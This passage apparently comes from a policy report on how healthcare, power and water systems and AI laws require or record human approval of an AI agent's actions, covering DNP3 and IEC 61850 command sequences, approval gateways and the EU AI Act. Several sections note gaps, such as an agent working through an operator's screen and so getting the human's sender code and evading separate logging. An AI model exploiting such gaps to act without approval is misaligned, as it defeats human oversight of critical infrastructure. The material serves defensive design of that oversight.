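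The exemption depends on a professional making the decision, so it doesn't cover software that doses a patient or issues a diagnosis on its own. The FDA generally assesses such software before sale and doesn't require a person to approve each action. It has authorized insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically, and in 2018 it authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. A manufacturer and the FDA can also agree in advance on which software changes won't need a new review.

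This is the healthcare version of approving settings in advance. It suits an insulin pump because the pump does one task, which its maker can test extensively. A general-purpose agent that can order scans, change medicines and message patients is harder to assess as one product.

Utah's agreements determine whether the state will enforce its prescribing laws, but they don't alter the FDA's authority or determine whether software is a medical device. Nolla's app examines a patient's face and chooses a treatment, and after the first stage no professional reviews that choice before the prescription goes out. The app would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption.

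### Strong signatures for a few drugs

Part 1311 is unusually strict compared with the rules for orders inside hospitals. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require a responsible practitioner to date, time and authenticate each order, but not to use a second factor or a digital signature. The practitioner can authenticate a spoken order after a nurse has given the drug. Hospitals may also use standing orders, which let nurses start specified treatments without waiting for a doctor.

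| Decision | Required approval | Evidence available to whoever carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled-substance prescription | The named prescriber signs that prescription | The prescriber's signature, or a field from audited software |
| Most other prescriptions | A licensed prescriber | Usually the prescriber's name and identifier |
| Hospital order | A responsible practitioner, sometimes afterwards | Usually an entry in the hospital's record system |
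| Doctronic renewal after the first phase | A protocol, with later review | A physician's name and an AI label |
| Coverage denial in California | A qualified health professional | The professional's name |
| Automatic insulin dose | None for each dose | The pump's settings |

The strictest sign-off rules cover controlled substances and are meant to prevent theft and misuse, not dosing errors. Insulin, warfarin and methotrexate can kill at the wrong dose, but none is a controlled substance. A surgeon would need two-factor authentication to sign an oxycodone prescription drafted by an AI system, but could sign an insulin order with a tenfold error after an ordinary login.

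A hospital could extend two-factor signing to a list of such drugs without new legislation, since many of its doctors already have the credentials. It would need to keep the list short, and its pharmacy system would have to reject any order for a listed drug that lacked a valid signature.

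## How do power, water and industrial systems confirm a command?

A pharmacy's software can reject an oxycodone prescription that arrives without proof of a signature. A controller that opens a circuit breaker usually receives no proof that a person approved the command, because engineers designed industrial protocols mainly to deliver commands intact to the right device. Any evidence of approval tends to be kept separately, in permits, shift logs and voice recordings.

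### Sensors, controllers and safety systems

A control system measures a physical process and adjusts it. In a water plant, sensors measure flow and chlorine, and controllers, which are small rugged computers, adjust pumps and valves to keep both on target. Operators watch the readings on screens, change the targets and send commands such as closing a valve. Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts the process down without waiting for a person if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. On the grid, protective relays do a similar job faster than a person could approve. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office computers.

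### Select before operate

Opening the wrong breaker can cut off a hospital, or leave a repair crew beside a line that is still live. Many control systems therefore require two matching messages, a method known as select-before-operate. In DNP3, a protocol common in North American power and water systems, opening breaker 4 takes five steps:

1. The control-centre software sends a *select* message with the breaker's number and the command "open".
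2. The controller at the substation checks that it can carry out the command, starts a timer and sends the details back.
3. The software compares the reply with what it sent.
4. If they agree, the software sends an *operate* message with the same details.
5. The controller opens the breaker only if this message matches the selection and arrives before the timer runs out.

If interference on the line changed the 4 to a 5 in either message, the details would no longer match and the controller would reject the command. Software Toolbox, an industrial software supplier, points out that the controller's final confirmation therefore also indicates that it performed the intended operation. Engineers choose the time limit, which Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings* gives in seconds.

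Because the timer is short, a person has to approve the command before the selection. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), a DNP3 controller can handle only one select-and-operate sequence at a time, and the next request it receives after the selection must be the operate message. AVEVA's software stops collecting readings from the controller during the sequence. If the software selected a breaker and then waited ten minutes for a signature, the selection would expire. A longer timer would leave the control room without fresh readings from that substation during the wait.

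IEC 61850, an international standard for substations, has a similar sequence. When software selects a breaker, the breaker is reserved for it until a time limit expires, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes a stricter version, in which the breaker's controller accepts commands only from that software while the reservation lasts.

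The stricter version also puts the intended position in the select message. The device can then check the command against its interlocks, which are rules that block unsafe combinations of switches, and refuse it before the operate message arrives (NettedAutomation, 2013). After the operate message, the device reports whether the command succeeded, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. The standard's term for this is "enhanced security", but the procedure guards against equipment and communication faults more than against attackers.

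Neither protocol shows that a person made the decision. Software can send both messages within a fraction of a second, and some control-room programs send both after a single click. An AI agent with access to the same program could send them without a click. Owners can also turn the sequence off. One ABB relay, for example, lets them choose between select-before-operate and direct commands.

Attackers exploited this gap in December 2015, when they took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used them to open breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The commands came from the usual software in the usual form, so matching one message against another could not have shown that they were unauthorized.

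### A code for people and a code for programs

IEC 61850 commands include a code for the type of sender. Codes 1 to 3 mean a command from an operator beside the equipment, in the substation's control room or at a remote control centre. Codes 4 to 6 mean an automatic command from the same three places.

The sending software supplies this code itself. In *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025), engineers set it in each program's configuration, so everything sent from the substation's operator screen has code 2. If an AI agent worked through that screen, its commands would also have code 2.

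The relay may also treat people and programs alike. Corna and Oliveira set a relay to accept commands only from equipment beside the breaker, then sent it commands with different codes. It carried out the local operator's command and the local automatic controller's, and rejected all four from the control room and the remote centre. In this design, the relay uses the code to restrict where a command may come from, and a person and a program in the same place have the same rights.

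Each command can also carry a sender identifier of up to 64 bytes. A utility could use it for an employee number, or for the 32-byte hash of an approval record to help an auditor match the command to the approval. However, the relay has no standard way to check what the identifier refers to. The codes also don't fit shared decisions well, since a command that an agent proposes and a person approves is neither purely manual nor purely automatic.

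### What the security standards add

The IEC 62351 standards add security to power-system protocols. The part for IEC 61850 (IEC, 2020) protects messages between devices in a substation and between the substation and its control centre, so an outsider who gets onto the network can't easily forge or alter a command.

Another part of the family defines roles, such as viewer, operator and engineer, and puts them in credentials that a device can check. Like an OAuth scope, a role covers many operations, so it can't show that anyone approved opening a particular breaker.

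DNP3's secure authentication checks individual commands. When a controller receives a sensitive command, it can reply with a challenge containing random data. The control-centre software calculates a code from the challenge, the command and a secret key, and the controller repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results differ, the controller rejects the command. The code covers the exact command, as Jordan Chen's signature covers the exact wire. A utility can give each user a separate key.

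An outsider still can't use the code as proof of approval, because the control centre and the controller hold the same key and either could have produced the code. The control-centre software also normally holds the users' keys, so it can answer a challenge when the user is away. If a utility gives the whole control centre one key, the code can't even be linked to a particular user.

IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial systems, comes closer to requiring approval. It has four security levels. From the second level up, a system must be able to identify each person uniquely, and higher levels add multi-factor login. The standard also requires systems to be able to establish whether a given person took a particular action. At the highest level, the system must support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. The standard's guidance warns against dual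 approval where safety depends on an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

These requirements cover what a product can do. They don't define a record that another company's controller could verify, and an owner who aims for a lower level doesn't need dual approval.

An incident at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows why unique logins matter. In February 2021 an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and reversed the change. The plant's computers shared one password for remote access. The FBI could not confirm that an intruder had made the change, and a former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake.

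### Licences, permits and bypasses

Most human authorization in these industries comes from rules about who may work at the controls and what they must do before acting. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the main rules for North America's high-voltage grid. In the US, these rules become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day.

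NERC requires certified operators at the desks that run the high-voltage grid in real time. When one of them gives a spoken instruction, such as to open a breaker at another company's substation, the listener must repeat it and the operator must confirm that the repetition is correct. This resembles select-before-operate, except that two people can also notice when an instruction makes no sense. A voice recording usually serves as evidence of the exchange.

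Before a crew works on equipment, an authorized person issues a permit and someone isolates, locks and tags the equipment. Control-room software often shows the tag on the breaker's symbol and blocks commands that would make the line live. The tag is a simple machine-readable record, though it specifies only what the software must not do.

Plants sometimes have to bypass a safety function, or temporarily switch it off, for instance to test a pressure sensor without stopping production. Under IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, plants should authorize and log each bypass, limit its duration and put other protection in place. Bypasses are good candidates for signed approval because they are rarely urgent and the safety controller can often detect which function is off and for how long.

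The strictest rules apply at US nuclear plants. Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and supervised trainees may operate a reactor's controls. Before anyone elsewhere in the plant operates equipment that could affect the reactor's power, a licensed operator at the controls must know and consent. An AI agent cannot hold a licence. Reactors do have automatic controls, but the NRC reviews them as part of the plant's design.

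| Procedure | Usual record | What software could check before a command |
|---|---|---|
| NERC operator certification | Certificate with an expiry date | The operator's qualification, but not approval of the command |
| Spoken grid instruction | Voice recording and log entry | Very little |
| Work permit | Paper form or database entry, and a tag on the screen | Whether the equipment has a tag |
| Safety bypass | Log entry, often with a key switch or alarm | Whether the bypass is on, but usually not who approved it |
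| Nuclear operator's licence | Licence and shift log | The operator's licence, but not consent to the action |

A utility could turn some of these into better evidence without changing the rules. If an electronic permit system already requires an authorized person to log in, it could also require that person to sign the breaker's number and the permitted times with a passkey.

### Official advice on AI

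The most detailed official advice on AI in control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It sorts systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might spot a failing pump. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the control network.

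CISA and its partners conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If an AI system only makes recommendations, they suggest handling those through the organisation's existing change-approval process. If it changes control logic directly, they advise setting safety thresholds or other points at which a person has to step in, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

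The agencies also want logs to identify an AI system separately from users and other machines. An agent that uses an operator's screen, and with it the operator's code, would defeat this. The guidance doesn't describe what a person's approval should contain or how a controller could check it. It is also voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act sets binding rules for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

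American grid bodies have so far mostly studied AI. NERC is a founding member of an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) initiative to assess AI before utilities use it in critical grid operations. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the planned framework will cover levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use. Those tiers could eventually help utilities decide which commands need approval. A March talk by Texas RE (2026), one of NERC's regional partners, included grid uses of AI and ways to reduce their risks.

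FERC has directed NERC to examine technologies such as predictive AI for reducing wildfire risk. FERC's recent security rules on access add password requirements for remote users and intrusion detection at lower-impact facilities, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. These measures make it harder for an outsider to send a command, but they don't determine whether a person must approve a command that an AI system proposes.

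Grid operators mostly describe AI's role as advisory. ERCOT, which operates most of Texas's grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of forecasts and recommendations that help operators decide faster. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services to test tools that could advise operators on power shutoffs during wildfires. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, says the aim is to augment human oversight without overwhelming operators, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

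The NRC has talked mainly about its own use of AI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that officials at the agency's September workshop said they were rewriting its AI strategy, and that its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wanted to judge success by how much administrative work inspectors were spared. For the same workshop, the NRC (2026) also scheduled progress updates on regulatory questions about AI.

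Those questions may soon become more practical. Idaho National Laboratory plans to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. The Department of Energy generally authorizes reactors at its own laboratories, so a successful demonstration wouldn't by itself change the licensing rules for commercial plants.

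### An agent proposes to open a feeder breaker

Suppose a utility has to replace a damaged pole on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to 1,800 homes and shops. An AI agent in the control centre reads the work order and finds that a neighbouring feeder has enough spare capacity to supply these customers. It proposes closing a switch that joins the two feeders and then opening the damaged feeder's breaker at 9 a.m.

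No utility is known to use exactly this process, but it could combine Schrock's approval record with the equipment that substations already have:

| Step | What happens | Where software could check the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent drafts the plan using read-only data | Nowhere; nobody has approved anything yet |
| Request | The utility's software builds a record with the substation, breaker, command, permit number and time window | Nowhere yet, but the software can confirm that the breaker exists and the permit covers it |
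| Approval | The shift operator studies the network diagram and signs | The signing app can reject anyone who isn't on shift |
| Release | A gateway compares the approval with the command and with live readings | Here, before any message reaches the relay |
| Select | The gateway selects the breaker, and the relay checks its interlocks | In the relay, if a future model could read the record |
| Operate | The gateway sends the matching command within the time limit, and the breaker opens | In the relay, as for the select message |
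| Result | The relay reports the new position, and the gateway stores the report with the approval | In an audit afterwards |

The joining switch must close before the breaker opens. Otherwise, all 1,800 customers would lose power, even though the operator had approved both commands. The operator could sign each command separately, or sign one record that lists them in order. A single record would interrupt the operator less often, but the gateway would then have to confirm that the switch has closed before releasing the command to open the breaker.

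Conditions can also change after the operator signs. Suppose the approval arrives at 8:50 and a fault shuts down the neighbouring feeder at 8:55. The signature is still valid at 9:00, but opening the breaker would now leave the customers without power. The record should state the conditions the operator relied on, such as the position of the joining switch and the highest safe load, and the gateway should compare them with live readings just before it acts.

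For this planned job, a five-minute wait for approval does little more than delay the crew. Waiting does more harm when the utility is restoring power. If 1,800 customers are without power and approving the command to close the breaker takes two minutes, the approval adds 60 customer-hours to the outage. A live wire in a road is more urgent still. The operator needs a direct way to open the breaker, outside the agent's approval process, and can explain the decision in the log afterwards.

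Opening the breaker doesn't make the line safe to touch. The crew still has to lock and tag the breaker, test the line for voltage and ground it before starting work. An approval record for the breaker command must not replace the work permit.

NERC's rules generally wouldn't cover this command, because they apply to the high-voltage grid and a feeder belongs to the local distribution network. Workplace safety law and the utility's own switching rules would largely determine who may approve the command.

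### Why old controllers need a gateway

Ideally the relay would verify the operator's signature, but most relays in service can't, and utilities often keep them for 15 or 20 years. The part of a DNP3 message that describes a breaker command is 11 bytes long, while a typical passkey signature takes about 64 bytes, not counting the record it signs. The message has no standard place for the signature or the record. Many old controllers also lack the processing power to verify signatures, a clock accurate enough to enforce an expiry time, or a connection for checking whether an operator's key is still valid. CISA and its partners also identify older equipment, which often lacks standard data formats and computing capacity, as an obstacle to adding AI.

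A gateway is a separate computer that receives the approval record, makes all the checks and then sends the ordinary select and operate messages, so the relays don't need to be replaced or given new software.

The gateway protects the breaker only if the agent has no other route to it. The utility must configure the relay or the network so that remote commands can come only from the gateway or the operators' emergency controls. Secure authentication in DNP3 or IEC 62351 lets newer relays verify that a command came from the gateway. For relays too old to support either, the utility must rely on firewalls and separate networks.

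CISA and its partners advise against giving AI systems a permanent connection into the control network. They prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out. The agent in the example could work from that data and leave its proposals in a queue outside the control network. The gateway would collect them there, so the agent would never connect directly to a relay.

Operators must still be able to control equipment when the gateway fails. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. In the design that Corna and Oliveira describe, staff at the breaker can always operate it by hand, whatever the relay's settings for remote commands, and can use a physical key there to block all remote commands. Protective relays should also keep tripping breakers without going through the gateway.

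The utility can install one gateway in the control centre or one in each substation. A central gateway is cheaper to run, but an attacker who reaches the communication line beyond it may be able to send commands directly to old relays. Substation gateways leave less of the line exposed, but the utility must then update and guard hundreds more computers. Either kind of gateway is a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can operate every breaker behind it without an approval.

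## What do general AI laws and standards say about human sign-off?

In the feeder example, neither the grid rules nor the protocols demanded the operator's signature, but the utility chose to require it. The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, also leaves most such choices open. It requires that people can oversee the riskiest AI systems, but people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features.

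### The power to step in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. These people must be able to interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

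Nothing in this list requires the system to wait for human approval. A bank's software could refuse a loan immediately and still comply, as long as a trained employee could reverse the refusal. But Article 14 also requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that irreversible actions need approval in advance. No court has tested that argument, because these duties don't apply yet.

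Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but those people don't have to sign anything.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to requiring approval of individual actions. It covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

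This resembles dual control, but the two people confirm an identification rather than approve an action. Once they agree that the man on camera is the man on the watchlist, the rule doesn't require them to approve stopping or questioning him. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to the recital (explanatory text) that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

The EU or a member state can by law waive the requirement for a second person in police, border, migration and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This is a large exception, because the agencies that do this work are among the most likely users of face recognition.

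Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the Act does require the system to be able to log who verified the match, along with the period of use, the database searched and the input that led to the match. The recital adds that automatically logging the separate verifications could be sufficient. Neither provision requires the people who verified the match to sign anything.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs of events that help people detect risks and monitor the system, but it does not specifically require them to name an approver. A credit-scoring system could log every score and omit the employee who reviewed a refusal. Deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but an applicant might not challenge a refusal until after that. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

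### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, including the one for medical devices. If an outside body must assess a product under one of these laws before sale, AI that is the product itself or a safety component of it is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these categories, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises the part on finance and public services. The table applies the rules to actions like those in the earlier examples.

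| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares or sends a $2.4 million wire | Normally no | Annex III doesn't list payments |
| Places orders to buy shares | Normally no | Annex III doesn't list trading |
| Scores a person's credit | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Scores a company's credit | No | The rule covers people only |
| Detects payment fraud | No | Annex III excludes it from credit scoring |
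| Prices a person's life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Decides who qualifies for public healthcare | Yes, if used by or for a public authority | Annex III lists it |
| Chooses a patient's treatment | Usually | Such software is usually a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Monitors water pressure to prevent harm | Yes, at a designated critical operator | It is a safety component |
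| Plans how to reroute power for repairs | Probably not | It organises work, and other equipment provides the protection |

Jordan Chen's wire transfer therefore falls outside Article 14, however large it is. The EU's rules for banks still apply, but its general AI law doesn't require anyone to oversee the agent that prepared the payment.

The infrastructure category covers only systems that directly protect people or property from physical harm and whose operator an EU country has designated as critical. The Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The draft still isn't always easy to apply. It counts some systems that detect worn parts as safety components, but excludes a system that predicts road maintenance because other safeguards exist.

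Whether a system is high-risk depends on what the supplier intends it to do, so adding a human approval step doesn't take it out of that category. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents for an official, but not if the system profiles people.

The same draft discourages companies from splitting a decision between several agents. If one agent collects an applicant's records, another estimates the risk and a third recommends a refusal, the Commission would assess them together. General-purpose agents can also count as high-risk. According to the European Commission, a supplier that markets an agent for almost any task can't avoid that status merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

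### A delay until December 2027

Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the full high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, so the later date applies to hospitals.

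Systems already in service on those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt. Keeping the exemption would be harder for an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, though the parties might argue about which changes are significant.

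### The missing standards

The EU AI Act describes what human oversight must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements.

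European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers how suppliers manage quality. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that following it creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17. That article doesn't cover human oversight or logging.

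| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI suppliers | Published and listed in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for formal comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; the German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How organisations manage AI | Published in 2023 |
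| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, still in development in July 2026 |

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft oversight standard, lists three kinds of measure: reviewing results afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has no separate category for approval before each action. It also has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which would matter for systems as fast as a protective relay.

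The draft is again stricter about biometric identification. One heading covers technical ways to block identifications that nobody has reviewed, and another covers how to keep reviewers independent. If the final text keeps these clauses, software would have to enforce human review of a face match, much as a payment engine would enforce Chen's approval.

The draft logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a corresponding clause on the people who review biometric matches. It would also require suppliers to consider whether a possible harm is irreversible. If it is, they would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months. Part of the draft's content relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither was final in June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

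ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set policies and assign responsibilities for AI, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, but it does not cover single actions. A bank could be certified under it while recording approvals in a spreadsheet. ISO/IEC 42105 deals with oversight directly, but only as guidance. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a comment period ending in February 2026 for ISO/IEC 42105, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as in development in July.

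None of the six has the stated purpose of defining a data format for approvals. The logging drafts may produce a common way to record that a reviewer looked at a face match, but a bank would need much more to check an approval of a wire transfer.

Standards bodies also work less openly than the IETF, which publishes its drafts for free. DIN charges at least €105.20 for its edition of the draft oversight standard. In November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop these texts (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

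In the meantime, companies have national guidance. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) published practical recommendations on human oversight, referred readers to the European draft, and promised to update its advice as the standards developed. Even a finished standard may be hard to enforce. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector using a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would press it in time.

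### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already regulates some decisions that the AI Act will cover later. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a typical example. A company can still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

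A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every computer-generated refusal. The Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone credit after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

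The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny making any decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

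The judgment set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly", but its reasoning matters for approval records. Suppose an agent recommends refusing loans, and an employee uses a passkey to approve 998 of its 1,000 recommendations. Even if every signature were genuine and matched the right application, a court could find that the agent had made the decisions, which would put the lender in breach of Article 22 unless an exception applied.

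High agreement alone doesn't prove the employee did nothing, since the agent might be accurate. Guidance from EU data protection authorities, revised in 2018, requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement was much more than symbolic.

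DLA Piper describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Under it, an organisation should be able to show that reviewers are trained, can suspend the system or disregard its output, and leave logs of their work. DLA Piper warns that a reviewer may formally be "in the loop" but have little time, information or practical power to disagree. Schrock's optional display hash could help show what information the employee had, but not whether they had enough time or felt free to reject the agent's advice.

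In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council has since agreed its position on the wider package of digital reforms, according to Arthur Cox, but the reforms aren't yet law.

### Britain and California define involvement

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

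California's privacy agency has written a more specific test. Its rules on automated decision-making cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved only if they:

1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
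3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

If nobody meets all three conditions, the company generally has to notify people in advance and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An approval record could support the third condition by identifying the policy that gave the reviewer authority. The company would need training records for the first. The second is the hardest to prove because a reviewer can sign after a glance as easily as after careful analysis.

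The rules also apply less widely in banks and hospitals than the list of decisions suggests, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial and health privacy laws cover.

### Singapore's checkpoints and China's right to refuse

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework comes closer than the AI Act to approval of individual actions. Under it, organisations should decide in advance where an agent must stop for human approval. Suitable checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

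The framework recommends showing approvers a short, clear request instead of a long log, and auditing whether their oversight works. A company that followed it would almost certainly make its treasury agent stop before Chen's wire. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't specify a data format for the approval, so the company's bank couldn't check from the framework alone that the agent had stopped.

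China's binding law gives people more power after an automated decision than before it. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision with a major effect on their interests, and can refuse one made solely by automated means. This is closer to GDPR Article 22 than to Singapore's checkpoints. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI that calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions.

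A company operating in Singapore and China could use the same approval screen for different reasons. In Singapore it would follow official advice about the agent's next action, while in China the screen could help show that a person took part in a decision about a customer.

### What counts as a signature?

Electronic signature law determines whether a court will accept an approval as a person's signature. The EU's eIDAS regulation recognises three levels of signature. A basic electronic signature can be a typed name, and a court may not reject it merely because it is electronic. An advanced signature must identify the signer, be uniquely linked to them, be created with data that they can keep under their sole control, and reveal any later change to the document. A qualified signature also needs a certified device and a certificate from a provider on an official list, and it has the same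 legal effect as a handwritten signature.

Chen's passkey could meet the conditions for an advanced signature. The hash reveals changes, and proper enrolment identifies Chen. Sole control is easier to prove for a separate security key than for a passkey synced to several devices through a cloud account. Without a qualified certificate, the signature wouldn't automatically have the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

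Under eIDAS, only a human can be a signatory. A company can use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and hasn't changed. If the treasury's agent applied that seal to the wire instruction, the bank would have evidence of the company's involvement but not of Chen's decision.

Human review of the transaction matters less under US law. The federal ESIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a signature or contract just because it is electronic. It also recognises contracts formed by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person's review at the time, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

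Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If Chen's agent orders office chairs from a supplier's agent, the company can't escape the contract just because nobody approved the order.

UETA gives companies a reason to offer a confirmation step. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with a company's electronic agent may be able to cancel the order if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must notify the company promptly, return any goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. This protection doesn't obviously help a customer whose own AI agent ordered 100 chairs, because it covers a person's own error and the customer made none while dealing with the seller.

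Signature law therefore makes Chen's approval better evidence but doesn't require it. It also doesn't settle whether Chen had authority to approve the wire, which depends on the company's rules and its agreement with the bank.

### Where laws refer to formats

General AI laws mostly describe a human role, such as overseer, reviewer or verifier. The laws on clinicians who review insurance denials and the FCA's guidance on accountable managers also mostly describe roles. Technical groups define the fields, hashes and signatures for recording approval, but they usually can't require anyone to use them. A company can therefore comply with the law while keeping poor records of approval, and better records are usually voluntary.

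A few laws connect legal duties to technical standards. The US rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances names federal standards for hashing and digital signatures, so a doctor's legal duty and the pharmacy's technical check can refer to the same ones. In 2015, under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the European Commission named signature formats from ETSI, a European standards body, that public authorities had to recognise. Those formats specify how to attach a signature to a document, but not what an approval of an AI agent's action must contain.

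In AI law, the most direct link between human sign-off and a technical standard concerns biometric identification. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match, Article 12 requires logs that identify them, and the draft logging standard has a clause about those people. The Act and the draft were written to fit together, and an annex to the draft matches its clauses to the Act. However, the standard is unfinished, and the Commission hasn't listed it in the Official Journal.

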